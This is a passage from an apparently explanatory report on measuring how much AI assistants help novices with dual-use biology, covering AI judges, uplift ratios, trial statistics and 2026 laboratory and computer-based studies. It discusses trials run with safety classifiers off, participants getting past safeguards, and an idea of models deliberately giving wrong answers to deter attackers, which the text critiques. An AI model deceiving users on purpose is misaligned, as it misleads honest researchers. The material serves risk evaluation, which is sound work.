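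The current version of the paper does not base its conclusions on the pilot, and there are good reasons for caution. The test set behind the table had only 18 underlying tasks. When a senior reviewer rated 50 randomly chosen answers from a later batch, the reviewer's score for harmful help was within one point of the original on only 64% of them. On 30 deliberately difficult answers, the figure was 47%. In several later batches, the graders agreed perfectly on hundreds or thousands of answers. Mahato treats this as a warning sign and suggests that many of those answers were repetitive and easy to rate.

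The pilot's main batch covered two models under three conditions and had 599 answers, with about two ratings each. At an assumed five minutes per rating and $100 an hour, expert rating would take around 100 hours and cost about $10,000. Each change to a provider's filters would require repeating at least part of the work.

Checking an AI judge costs much less. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, puts the cost of measuring and correcting for a judge's severity at a few hundred dollars. It also found that providers changed the models behind the judges without notice and withdrew one during a study, so the check has to be repeated.

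Experts are an imperfect standard too, because they disagree with each other. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German legal problems, human reviewers' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 points, while the AI judge's average score was almost identical to theirs. A judge that disagrees with one expert may therefore still be within the normal range of expert opinion. But the AI judge followed the reviewers' marks for correctness less closely when an AI system had written the answer, which is a concern for biology assistants because all their answers are written by AI.

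Experts can save time by reviewing an AI judge's scores instead of grading everything themselves. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), one expert accepted 74% of an AI judge's scores and another accepted 71%. However, an expert who has just read the judge's confident explanation may agree with it too readily. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that the output of AI judges often appears coherent and plausible even when it is wrong.

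Blind grading of a sample avoids that problem. For *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, a security expert graded a sample without seeing the AI judges' results. The expert and the judges differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints, and their scores correlated at 0.96. The judges had a detailed rubric divided into separate checkpoints, which fits Mahato's finding that narrow questions work better than a long form.

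Evaluators of biology assistants could do the same with real drafts and redactions. Experts would grade a random sample blind, one criterion at a time. The AI judge would grade the rest only if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The sample should include many redactions near the boundary, where the pilot's graders and senior reviewer disagreed most.

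## Uplift: what a person gains from the assistant

Uplift is the difference between what a person can accomplish with the assistant and what the same person could accomplish with their other resources. An expert can confirm that an answer is correct and detailed, but the person who receives it may still fail at the task. The Frontier Model Forum classes trials that measure uplift as controlled studies, separate from benchmarks and red-teaming, which test only the model.

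Uplift also differs from access to information. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the student why her bacteria stopped producing the enzyme. If a quick search would have given her the same diagnosis, the uplift is close to zero. If she would have needed three weeks to find it, the assistant has saved her three weeks, even though the information was public. So an AI company that defends an answer by pointing out that its content was already public has not shown that the answer gives no uplift. A large uplift also does not by itself establish a large risk.

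Organisations use the word "uplift" inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses it for any increase in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help for bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, applies it to differences between versions of a model. A misleading assistant can also leave people worse off, even though "uplift" suggests improvement, so a trial needs a measure that can show a loss.

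### Person, machine and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include at least three conditions. In the first, people work with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and their performance is H. In the second, the AI system does the task alone, and its performance is AI. In the third, people use the system through a realistic interface, and their performance is HAI. Two ratios follow:

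U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The uplift ratio, U, is people's success rate with the AI divided by their success rate alone. The synergy ratio, S, instead divides by the success rate of whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time alone, the AI 40%, and people with the AI 30%. U is 3, so the assistant has tripled people's success rate. But S is 0.75, so they would have done better by copying the AI's answers. Uplift could therefore rise without any change to the model, because users could learn when to rely on it. A trial that doesn't test the AI alone would miss this room for improvement.

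*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices assisted by AI scored lower on a molecular biology test than a model alone (0.253 versus 0.492).

Whether a person working with an AI outperforms the AI alone seems to depend largely on whether the person catches its mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) found synergy in three of seven medical studies. In the other four, the AI outperformed unaided people, but the people working with it failed to correct its errors. A biology novice is poorly placed to correct such errors, while an expert may correct many. However, most research on synergy concerns choices between fixed options or numerical estimates. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, only 9% of the measured effects came from open-ended tasks, so its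 results may not apply to planning an experiment.

The AI-alone condition works well for written and in silico tasks. A chatbot can't do bench work by itself, so evaluators have to either omit the condition or connect the model to laboratory equipment, which makes it a different system.

### What a fivefold gain means

The same result can look large or small depending on how evaluators express it. Here are three invented cases:

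| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio U | Difference | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5 | 2 points | Unchanged |
| Trained users | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | Unchanged |
| Experts | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 points | 6 weeks falls to 3 |

Published criteria differ on which of these cases is serious. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, which only the novices reach. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) requires, among other conditions, a gain of at least 10% of the measurement scale, which only the trained users reach. A sample report by McCaslin and colleagues uses a gain of 30 percentage points as one sign of elevated concern, which none of the three groups reaches. The experts meet none of these thresholds,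 although they now work twice as fast.

If completing the task is all an attacker must do, the expected number of extra successes is the number of people who try multiplied by the increase in success rate from using the assistant. With 1,000 people in each group, a 2-point increase among novices would add 20 successes, and a 20-point increase among trained users would add 200. Novices would account for more of the extra successes only if they outnumbered trained users by more than ten to one. Even a 2-point increase may be unacceptable when a single success could cause many deaths.

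The ratio is more useful when the task is one of several independent steps, because a fivefold gain on one step makes overall success five times as likely if the chances of completing the other steps stay the same. The absolute increase in the chance of overall success can still be tiny, so for rare and severe harm evaluators need both figures, and estimates of how many people would try and how likely they are to complete the other steps.

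Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and, in their view, can be compared across tasks and types of score. But it has a ceiling. If 40% of people succeed without the assistant, U cannot exceed 2.5. A ratio also requires a scale with a true zero. On a quality scale from 1 to 10, an improvement from 2 to 4 gives U = 2. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 9, the improvement is from 1 to 3 and U = 3.

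Readers should also check whether a study reports a ratio of success rates or a ratio of odds. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval for that figure is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4.

### When nobody succeeds without help

If nobody in the unassisted group succeeds, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. It would be alarming if the assistant enabled people to do something dangerous that they had no chance of doing without it.

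But a trial measures H in a sample. If 20 unassisted people all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If one of 20 assisted people then succeeds, U is infinite, although chance could easily explain the difference. U is also infinite whether the assistant raises success from zero to 1% or to 90%, so it doesn't show how often assisted people succeed. If nobody succeeds in either group, U is undefined.

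Even when H is slightly above zero, one person's result can change the ratio greatly. With 200 people in each group, the novices' rates in the table amount to one success without the assistant and five with it. One more unassisted success would halve U from 5 to 2.5, and one fewer would make it infinite. A report should therefore give the number of successes in each group and confidence intervals for both the ratio and the difference.

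Evaluators should also report time saved, because a faster attacker can make more attempts before money runs out or someone notices. But comparing the average times of those who finish can mislead. Suppose two of ten people finish without the assistant, both in 10 days. With it, the same two finish in 5 days, and four others, who would otherwise have failed, finish in 20. The average rises from 10 days to 15, although the assistant made nobody slower. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting what share of each group has finished by each day.

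### Design choices that change the result

Uplift is measured relative to a comparison group, and what that group can use varies between studies. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some comparison groups had only a basic internet search, while others could consult human experts or use alternative software. Search engines now include AI-written summaries, so researchers who want a comparison without AI have to switch these off. This makes the comparison cleaner but less representative of how people actually use the internet.

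A developer that compares each model only with the one before can miss a large total gain. Suppose five successive releases each raise novices' success rate by 4 points, taking it from 10% to 30%. The success rate has tripled, but no single release has crossed a 10-point threshold. Comparing each model with the same no-AI baseline would reveal the accumulated gain, and comparing the newest release with the tools available today would show what it adds.

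The materials researchers give both groups also affect the measured uplift. On one virology task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the group with the assistant did no better than the group without it. The researchers suspect that much of the help the assistant could have given was in finding that paper.

Researchers cannot recruit the malicious people they are concerned about, so they recruit people with similar skills. Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have completed at least one college course in a relevant life science, but not a degree in the field. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know more about the subject.

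Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Training can reduce this problem, but if only the assisted group is trained, it may also learn some biology from the lessons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both groups.

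A determined attacker may work much harder than a paid volunteer. Bonuses for good results can increase effort, but they also give the comparison group a reason to use AI secretly. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without the assistant and 30% with it. If one in five people in the comparison group cheats, that group's rate rises to 14% and the measured U falls from 3 to about 2.1. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants on the written tasks by the hour, without performance incentives, so participants had little reason to cheat but perhaps also less motivation to persist.

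Team members can divide the work and correct one another, and one of them may already have the skill the assistant would supply. They also share what they learn, so researchers should assign whole teams to one condition or the other. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of teams than to the number of people.

Longer trials give people time to learn, both with and without the assistant. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. They call the help with revision "revisionist" uplift and help with writing a plan from scratch "generative" uplift. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the measured revisionist uplift includes any improvement that a second day's work alone would have brought. They also call a gain material only if it includes both kinds of uplift, which could exclude a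 model that helps greatly with new plans but very little with existing ones.

An uplift study needs to keep the tools and the model version fixed, or at least record them. People with access to several models can check one answer against another, and uploading photographs may help with lab work. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, while the team was still preparing its study.

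A trial with the safeguards on measures what ordinary users gain from the product, while one with them off gives an idea of what someone who bypassed them would gain. If 10% of people succeed without AI, 12% with the protected model and 30% with the unprotected one, the safeguards have removed 18 of the 20 percentage points of uplift. That result would apply only to people who try no harder than the participants to get past the safeguards.

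Participants nearly always know whether they have the assistant, and their expectations may affect how well they do. Researchers can at least keep the graders from knowing which participants had it, as Gupta and colleagues did.

### Novices and experts

Novices' success rate without help is often near zero, so even modest help can produce a large ratio. Researchers can see a difference between the groups only if some assisted novices can complete the task. The same task may be useless for testing experts. If 90% of them succeed without help, there is almost no room for improvement, and researchers could learn little from a U of 1 about whether the assistant helps with harder problems. Tests of experts need tasks that experts usually fail or take a long time to complete.

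If assisted novices outperform unassisted experts, the result suggests that the assistant can replace some training on that task. It doesn't show how much the experts would gain from the same assistant.

### Checking a proxy task

Almost every misuse study relies on a proxy task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether uplift on a proxy predicts uplift on other tasks. They would describe each task by 18 features, such as the expertise it requires, the materials it uses and how easily others could detect it, and use these to calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

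The proposal is useful mainly as a research plan. Its main text requires the proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks (an R² above 0.25), while the appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. In the appendix's worked example, a proxy has an 88% chance of being valid, but Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the coefficients for illustration. With those coefficients, a proxy with no similarity to the target would still have a 68% chance, so nobody should use the numbers to approve a real test.

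Researchers can test the method only on pairs of safe tasks. They could, for example, measure uplift on a short laboratory exercise, publish a prediction for a longer, harmless project, and then run the project. Several successful predictions would justify some confidence in similar proxies, but extending that confidence to an attack would still depend on expert judgement rather than calculation. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to survey specialists about a proxy's quality before the study begins, so that the results cannot influence their answers.

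Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that purely written or computer-based tasks, such as planning, were highly dubious proxies for realistic threats. Physical tasks are more realistic, but a laboratory can usually equip participants for only one or two of the possible methods. An assistant that gives no uplift with one method might still help with another.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no effect

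The first uplift studies were small. In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information, but it had no comparison group. A RAND study published in 2024 compared 15 teams and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans, with U at 0.94. OpenAI's study of the same year had 100 participants, 25 in each condition, and its U of 1.15 was not significant either. Both samples were too small to rule out uplift, though people sometimes cite the results as evidence that chatbots of the time gave none.

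Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the assistant and 15 of 100 succeed with it. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +14. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gain of 14 points, which would more than double the success rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing to support a claim that the uplift is small. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain as large as the margin and the other to rule out an equally large loss. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between a loss and a gain of that size. With a margin of 10 points, the example fails because its 90% interval extends from about −3 to +13.

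With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the 90% interval would be about 3 to 7 points. The assistant's effect would then be statistically significant but reliably smaller than the margin. A developer concerned only about harm can drop the test for a loss, but it still has to justify the margin, because 10 points would be far too generous for a severe enough outcome.

The number of participants a study needs depends on the baseline success rate as well as the smallest ratio of concern. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern at the 5% significance level. By the usual approximation, this takes about 950 people per group for a rise in success rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, but fewer than 30 for a rise from 10% to 50%, although U is 5 in both cases. A newer study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026),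 acknowledges that low success rates in both groups limit what its finding of no improvement can show.

Researchers also disagree about how much evidence to demand before reporting uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. Gupta and colleagues use 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides it by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.0025. Vaccaro and colleagues object that such corrections can hide real dangers, and consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. But without a correction, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm when the assistant has no effect.

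The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A strict standard for announcing that a model gives uplift is reasonable, as long as nobody treats a failure to meet it as evidence that the model is safe. Researchers can name one main outcome in advance and publish results for the other outcomes both with and without correction for multiple comparisons.

A study too small to determine the size of the uplift can still show how it happens. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on an underpowered pilot, argues that researchers should focus more on these mechanisms than on statistical significance. For example, an observer might see that the assistant helps people recover from mistakes but not avoid them, and a developer could use this to decide where to place a safeguard.

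### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Human trials can take months, and companies release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift varies with benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is that score's weight. Once researchers had estimated the weights, they could enter a new model's scores and get a predicted U within hours. They would still run trials as spot checks and whenever the prediction exceeded a set threshold.

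There is too little data at present to establish how well benchmark scores predict uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier studies contains only nine values of U, from five studies with different tasks and participants. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which ones predict uplift, and a saturated benchmark can't predict further increases in uplift.

In the same table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a U of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial and 1.5 in another trial of the same kind of planning task. The difference may come from chance, the participants or the procedure, but a formula based only on the model's benchmark scores would predict the same uplift in both. A usable formula would also need to include the users' skill, the safeguards, the tools and the length of the trial.

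A model's score when it does the trial task alone would probably predict the trial's result better than a general biology benchmark would, at least for work on a computer. Researchers could test this by predicting the result of each new trial before running it and publishing how far off they were. Until such predictions have a good record, a high one is a sound reason to run a trial early, but researchers would have little reason to skip a trial because of a low one, since the newest model may be better than any used to develop the formula.

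## What trials with novices have found

Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much AI models help novices in biology, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a laboratory trial, novices with AI models completed the main tasks no more often than novices without them. In the other, which used written and computer-based tasks, novices with AI models were right more than three times as often as those without. Participants in both studies used largely the same models, most of them from the first half of 2025.

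### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the laboratory trial and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half of the participants had a background in biological subjects. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

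Active Site preregistered the trial, meaning it recorded its main question and method before participants started. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, and the researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

Participants worked alone towards stated goals, with no protocols and no teaching apart from safety training. Three core tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. A participant counted as a success only after completing all three. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

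Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so on this comparison alone, the models could have cut novices' chances to about a quarter of what they would have been, or more than doubled them.

### Partial progress

The results for individual tasks look somewhat better for the models. The table also shows the success rates that the researchers assumed when they planned the trial.

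| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 53% | 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 40.4% |

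The largest difference was in growing cells, where the assisted group also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, with 80% of the assisted group succeeding, compared with 62.5% of the unassisted group. Similar numbers in each group missed the attendance requirement, so uneven drop-out probably does not explain the result. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one result of this size could be due to chance.

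They also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The assisted group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, reports 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception. Either count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few people who get far can put their group ahead on many steps.

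The team combined the results from all five tasks using a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. If the Bayesian model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI models give any benefit.

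This estimate depends on pooling the tasks, which was not planned. The model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, although the observed ratio was below 1, because it also uses the better results on other tasks. Pooling is reasonable with nine successes in total, but it assumes that help with one task is evidence about help with another, and the five tasks differ enough for that assumption to matter. A small benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial does not establish one.

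### Why so few successes settle so little

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Active Site planned for 90% power, which required about 75 people in each group if success rose from 18.8% without AI to 40.4% with it. The assumed success rate for growing cells was nearly right for the group without AI. But the other two core tasks proved far harder than expected from the pilot work, so the trial had much less power than planned.

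The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the assistant. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The formula gives these numbers for detecting a doubling:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
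|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 78 |
| 10% | 20% | about 196 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 317 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

At the trial's actual baseline success rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would have taken about four times as many people as it had. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and lowers the requirement to about 250 people. The team calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success, which at this baseline is nearly a doubling of their success rate.

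One or two participants could also have changed the main result. If six assisted participants had succeeded instead of four, the ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79. Many readers would then have drawn the opposite conclusion, although the result would have been equally uninformative.

The trial shows that few novices with mid-2025 models could complete this work in eight weeks, although it can't show how much the models helped. Four of the 77 people in the assisted group succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate.

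The result surprised people who study the question. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the assisted group, and the second figure is well outside the interval. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%.

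The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell slightly after they learned the results, from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate, when they imagined a future trial with a fivefold uplift, in which 25% of assisted novices and 5% of the others succeeded. These estimates are opinions, and they include outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents, but they are one of the few attempts to quantify how novices' success at laboratory tasks would affect the risk of an outbreak.

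### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that required no laboratory work. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, which let the researchers compare each person's results in both conditions. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks that lasted up to 13 hours. Most did a single task in one condition.

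The assisted novices scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices using only the internet. On a similar test about human pathogens, the averages were 41.3% and 10.4%. The gap was widest on one of the coding tasks, where novices averaged 77.8% with AI models and 16.7% without them. The exception was the long virology task for which everyone received the key paper. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so its result is weak evidence either way.

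The assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks for which expert scores were available. They averaged more than the experts' 22.2% on VCT and 31.0% on the pathogen test, but less than the experts' 32.5% on a test of molecular biology. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The comparison therefore shows what a patient novice with AI models can achieve on paper, but not that the novice has become as capable as an expert.

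The written results also come from only ten people. Asking them more questions would measure those ten more precisely but show little about how other novices would do. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which may have made them better than a typical novice at getting useful answers. Even so, a fivefold difference on VCT is too large to dismiss, and results differed in the same direction on nearly every benchmark.

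### When the person adds little

On many of the benchmarks, the AI models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In molecular biology, the models alone scored nearly twice as high as assisted novices, and on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5% compared with 42.2%. On the pathogen test, the average model alone scored about the same as assisted novices.

Assisted novices did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. They scored 27.8% on the biology questions used in the study, while the model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models complement each other on less structured problems. But a few participants found questions from this benchmark posted online in full, so the team stopped collecting data for it early. The novices' higher score may partly reflect what they could look up.

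Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, but they lacked the knowledge to do so. About half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Both groups were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% certain, assisted participants scored about 45% on average and unassisted participants about 35%. An attacker who learned to defer to the best model more often might do better than these participants, at least on questions with fixed answers.

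Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the assisted novices gave no indication, in their written comments, of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards barely hinder dangerous use in realistic situations. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An AI system coded the comments, and the 89.6% would include participants who never mentioned safeguards. Many of the tasks may also never have triggered a safeguard, because they were benchmark questions relevant to biosecurity, not explicit requests for help with a weapon.

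It is also unclear what the percentages are percentages of. The study reports that 83.1% of assisted novices tried to verify the models' output, but 83.1% isn't a whole number of people in any group of 57 or fewer. The study probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark they worked on. The results still suggest that refusals were not a constant obstacle, but they can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail.

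### Why the two results differ

The results for individual tasks in the Active Site trial don't fit well with the simplest explanation, that AI models help with thinking and not with manual work. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which requires careful handling and a trained eye. The assisted group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, even though that task begins with working out which materials to use, a problem that can be solved at a computer. Assisted participants submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to submit correct ones.

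A better explanation is that novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions have already done that. Many novices also made limited use of the models. Assisted participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, which might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

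Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer separately, so a novice who got one question wrong could still gain credit on the next. The laboratory study's main measure required one person to complete three tasks in a limited time, and a single unnoticed mistake could use up weeks. An assistant that helps with many small steps could therefore raise benchmark scores a great deal even if almost everyone using it still failed to complete all three laboratory tasks.

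Because of these differences, both results can be correct, and neither study shows how large a laboratory gain to expect from a given benchmark gain. The laboratory trial covered five tasks in one place, most participants came from scientific courses, and the researchers supplied the equipment and materials. A gain too small to detect there might be larger for people with more time or better prompting skills, or might vanish for people who first had to find and equip a laboratory.

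### Wrong advice in the transcripts

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of assisted participants' questions and the models' responses. They focused on the DNA task because a model should be able to determine from the sequences which materials a participant needs.

Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks of the 60 assisted participants who requested materials, and found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Another 27 had used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and four had the right combination but an unsuitable method. In the original analysis, Active Site had counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several items, with the right ones among them.

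Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original count implied a 21% success rate at the bench (12 of 56). Under the new count, hands-on work could explain 17 failures rather than 44, about 61% fewer. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% a maximum for success at the bench, because nobody knows how the people with a wrong approach would have done with the right one. Those who worked out a sound approach may also have been more able.

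Wrong advice appears to have caused many of the faulty plans, since novices can't catch errors that look plausible. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The 41% figure covers only people who had AI models. People without AI also choose wrong materials, so researchers would need to compare both groups' notebooks to know how much wrong advice reduced the uplift. About 18% of the internet group completed the DNA task without a model. If half of that group's plans were also faulty, the models merely failed to give people an advantage, but if far fewer were, the models made people's plans worse.

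Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter attackers better than refusals do, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere. The transcripts from the laboratory trial give this idea some accidental support, since wrong advice seems to have led people to spend weeks on approaches that didn't work. But a provider that misled users on purpose would also mislead every honest researcher whom its filters wrongly flagged. Those researchers may never discover that an answer was deliberately wrong, whereas they can appeal against a refusal or switch to another model.

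### What better advice would change

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the old advice with advice from 2026 models. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

This is good evidence that one obstacle has become smaller. The improvement with poor prompts matters most, because it reduces the skill users need. If a newer model recommends the right materials in response to the same vague question that its predecessor got wrong, more novices in a new trial should start their bench work with a sound plan. Researchers can test this cheaply, because the difference between the groups should appear at the planning stage, within the first weeks.

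Comparing advice is much less useful for estimating how many people would finish. In a real conversation, the user's next message depends on the last reply, so a model that gives a better first answer will soon get questions that aren't in any old transcript. The user may also misunderstand or distrust the advice. Participants who get past planning will reach steps that few people attempted in 2025, where the models' advice has been tested less.

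If better advice had led all 60 people to a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task, or 32% of the assisted group instead of 16%. If the share completing all three core tasks had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 5.2% to about 10.8%. These estimates are rough and probably too high, since 41% is itself a maximum. Even so, correcting the most visible error in the transcripts would not guarantee a clear result in a trial of the original size, because distinguishing 10.8% from the internet group's 6.6% with 80% power would take around 700 people in each group.

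### How hard laboratory skill is to learn

The reanalysis adds to a long dispute about tacit knowledge. If such hands-on know-how is essential and slow to acquire, a novice would fail even with a perfect adviser. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes much more than having its genetic material. According to the article, a textbook alone can't teach a person to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it next time.

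In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio essay from October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices.

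Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition, each year. Many people can therefore learn the skills, but most of them had teachers, and students in a competition usually have a team, while a person working alone and in secret has neither.

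The laboratory trial is a better test because its participants had no teachers. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks. Active Site had expected this task to be hard for beginners because it relies on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, so the result supports Jia and colleagues. The low success rates for the other core tasks are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they first seemed, because the reanalysis showed that many people had failed at DNA assembly with a plan that could not work. There is no such breakdown for virus production, where only 12% to 18% of participants succeeded even with materials and equipment provided.

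In the survey by Parry and colleagues, virologists made the most optimistic forecasts about beginners, even though they know the manual difficulties best. They may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, or they may have expected the tasks to come with clearer instructions. Either way, an expert's impression of how hard a technique is for novices deserves less weight than a count of novices who managed it.

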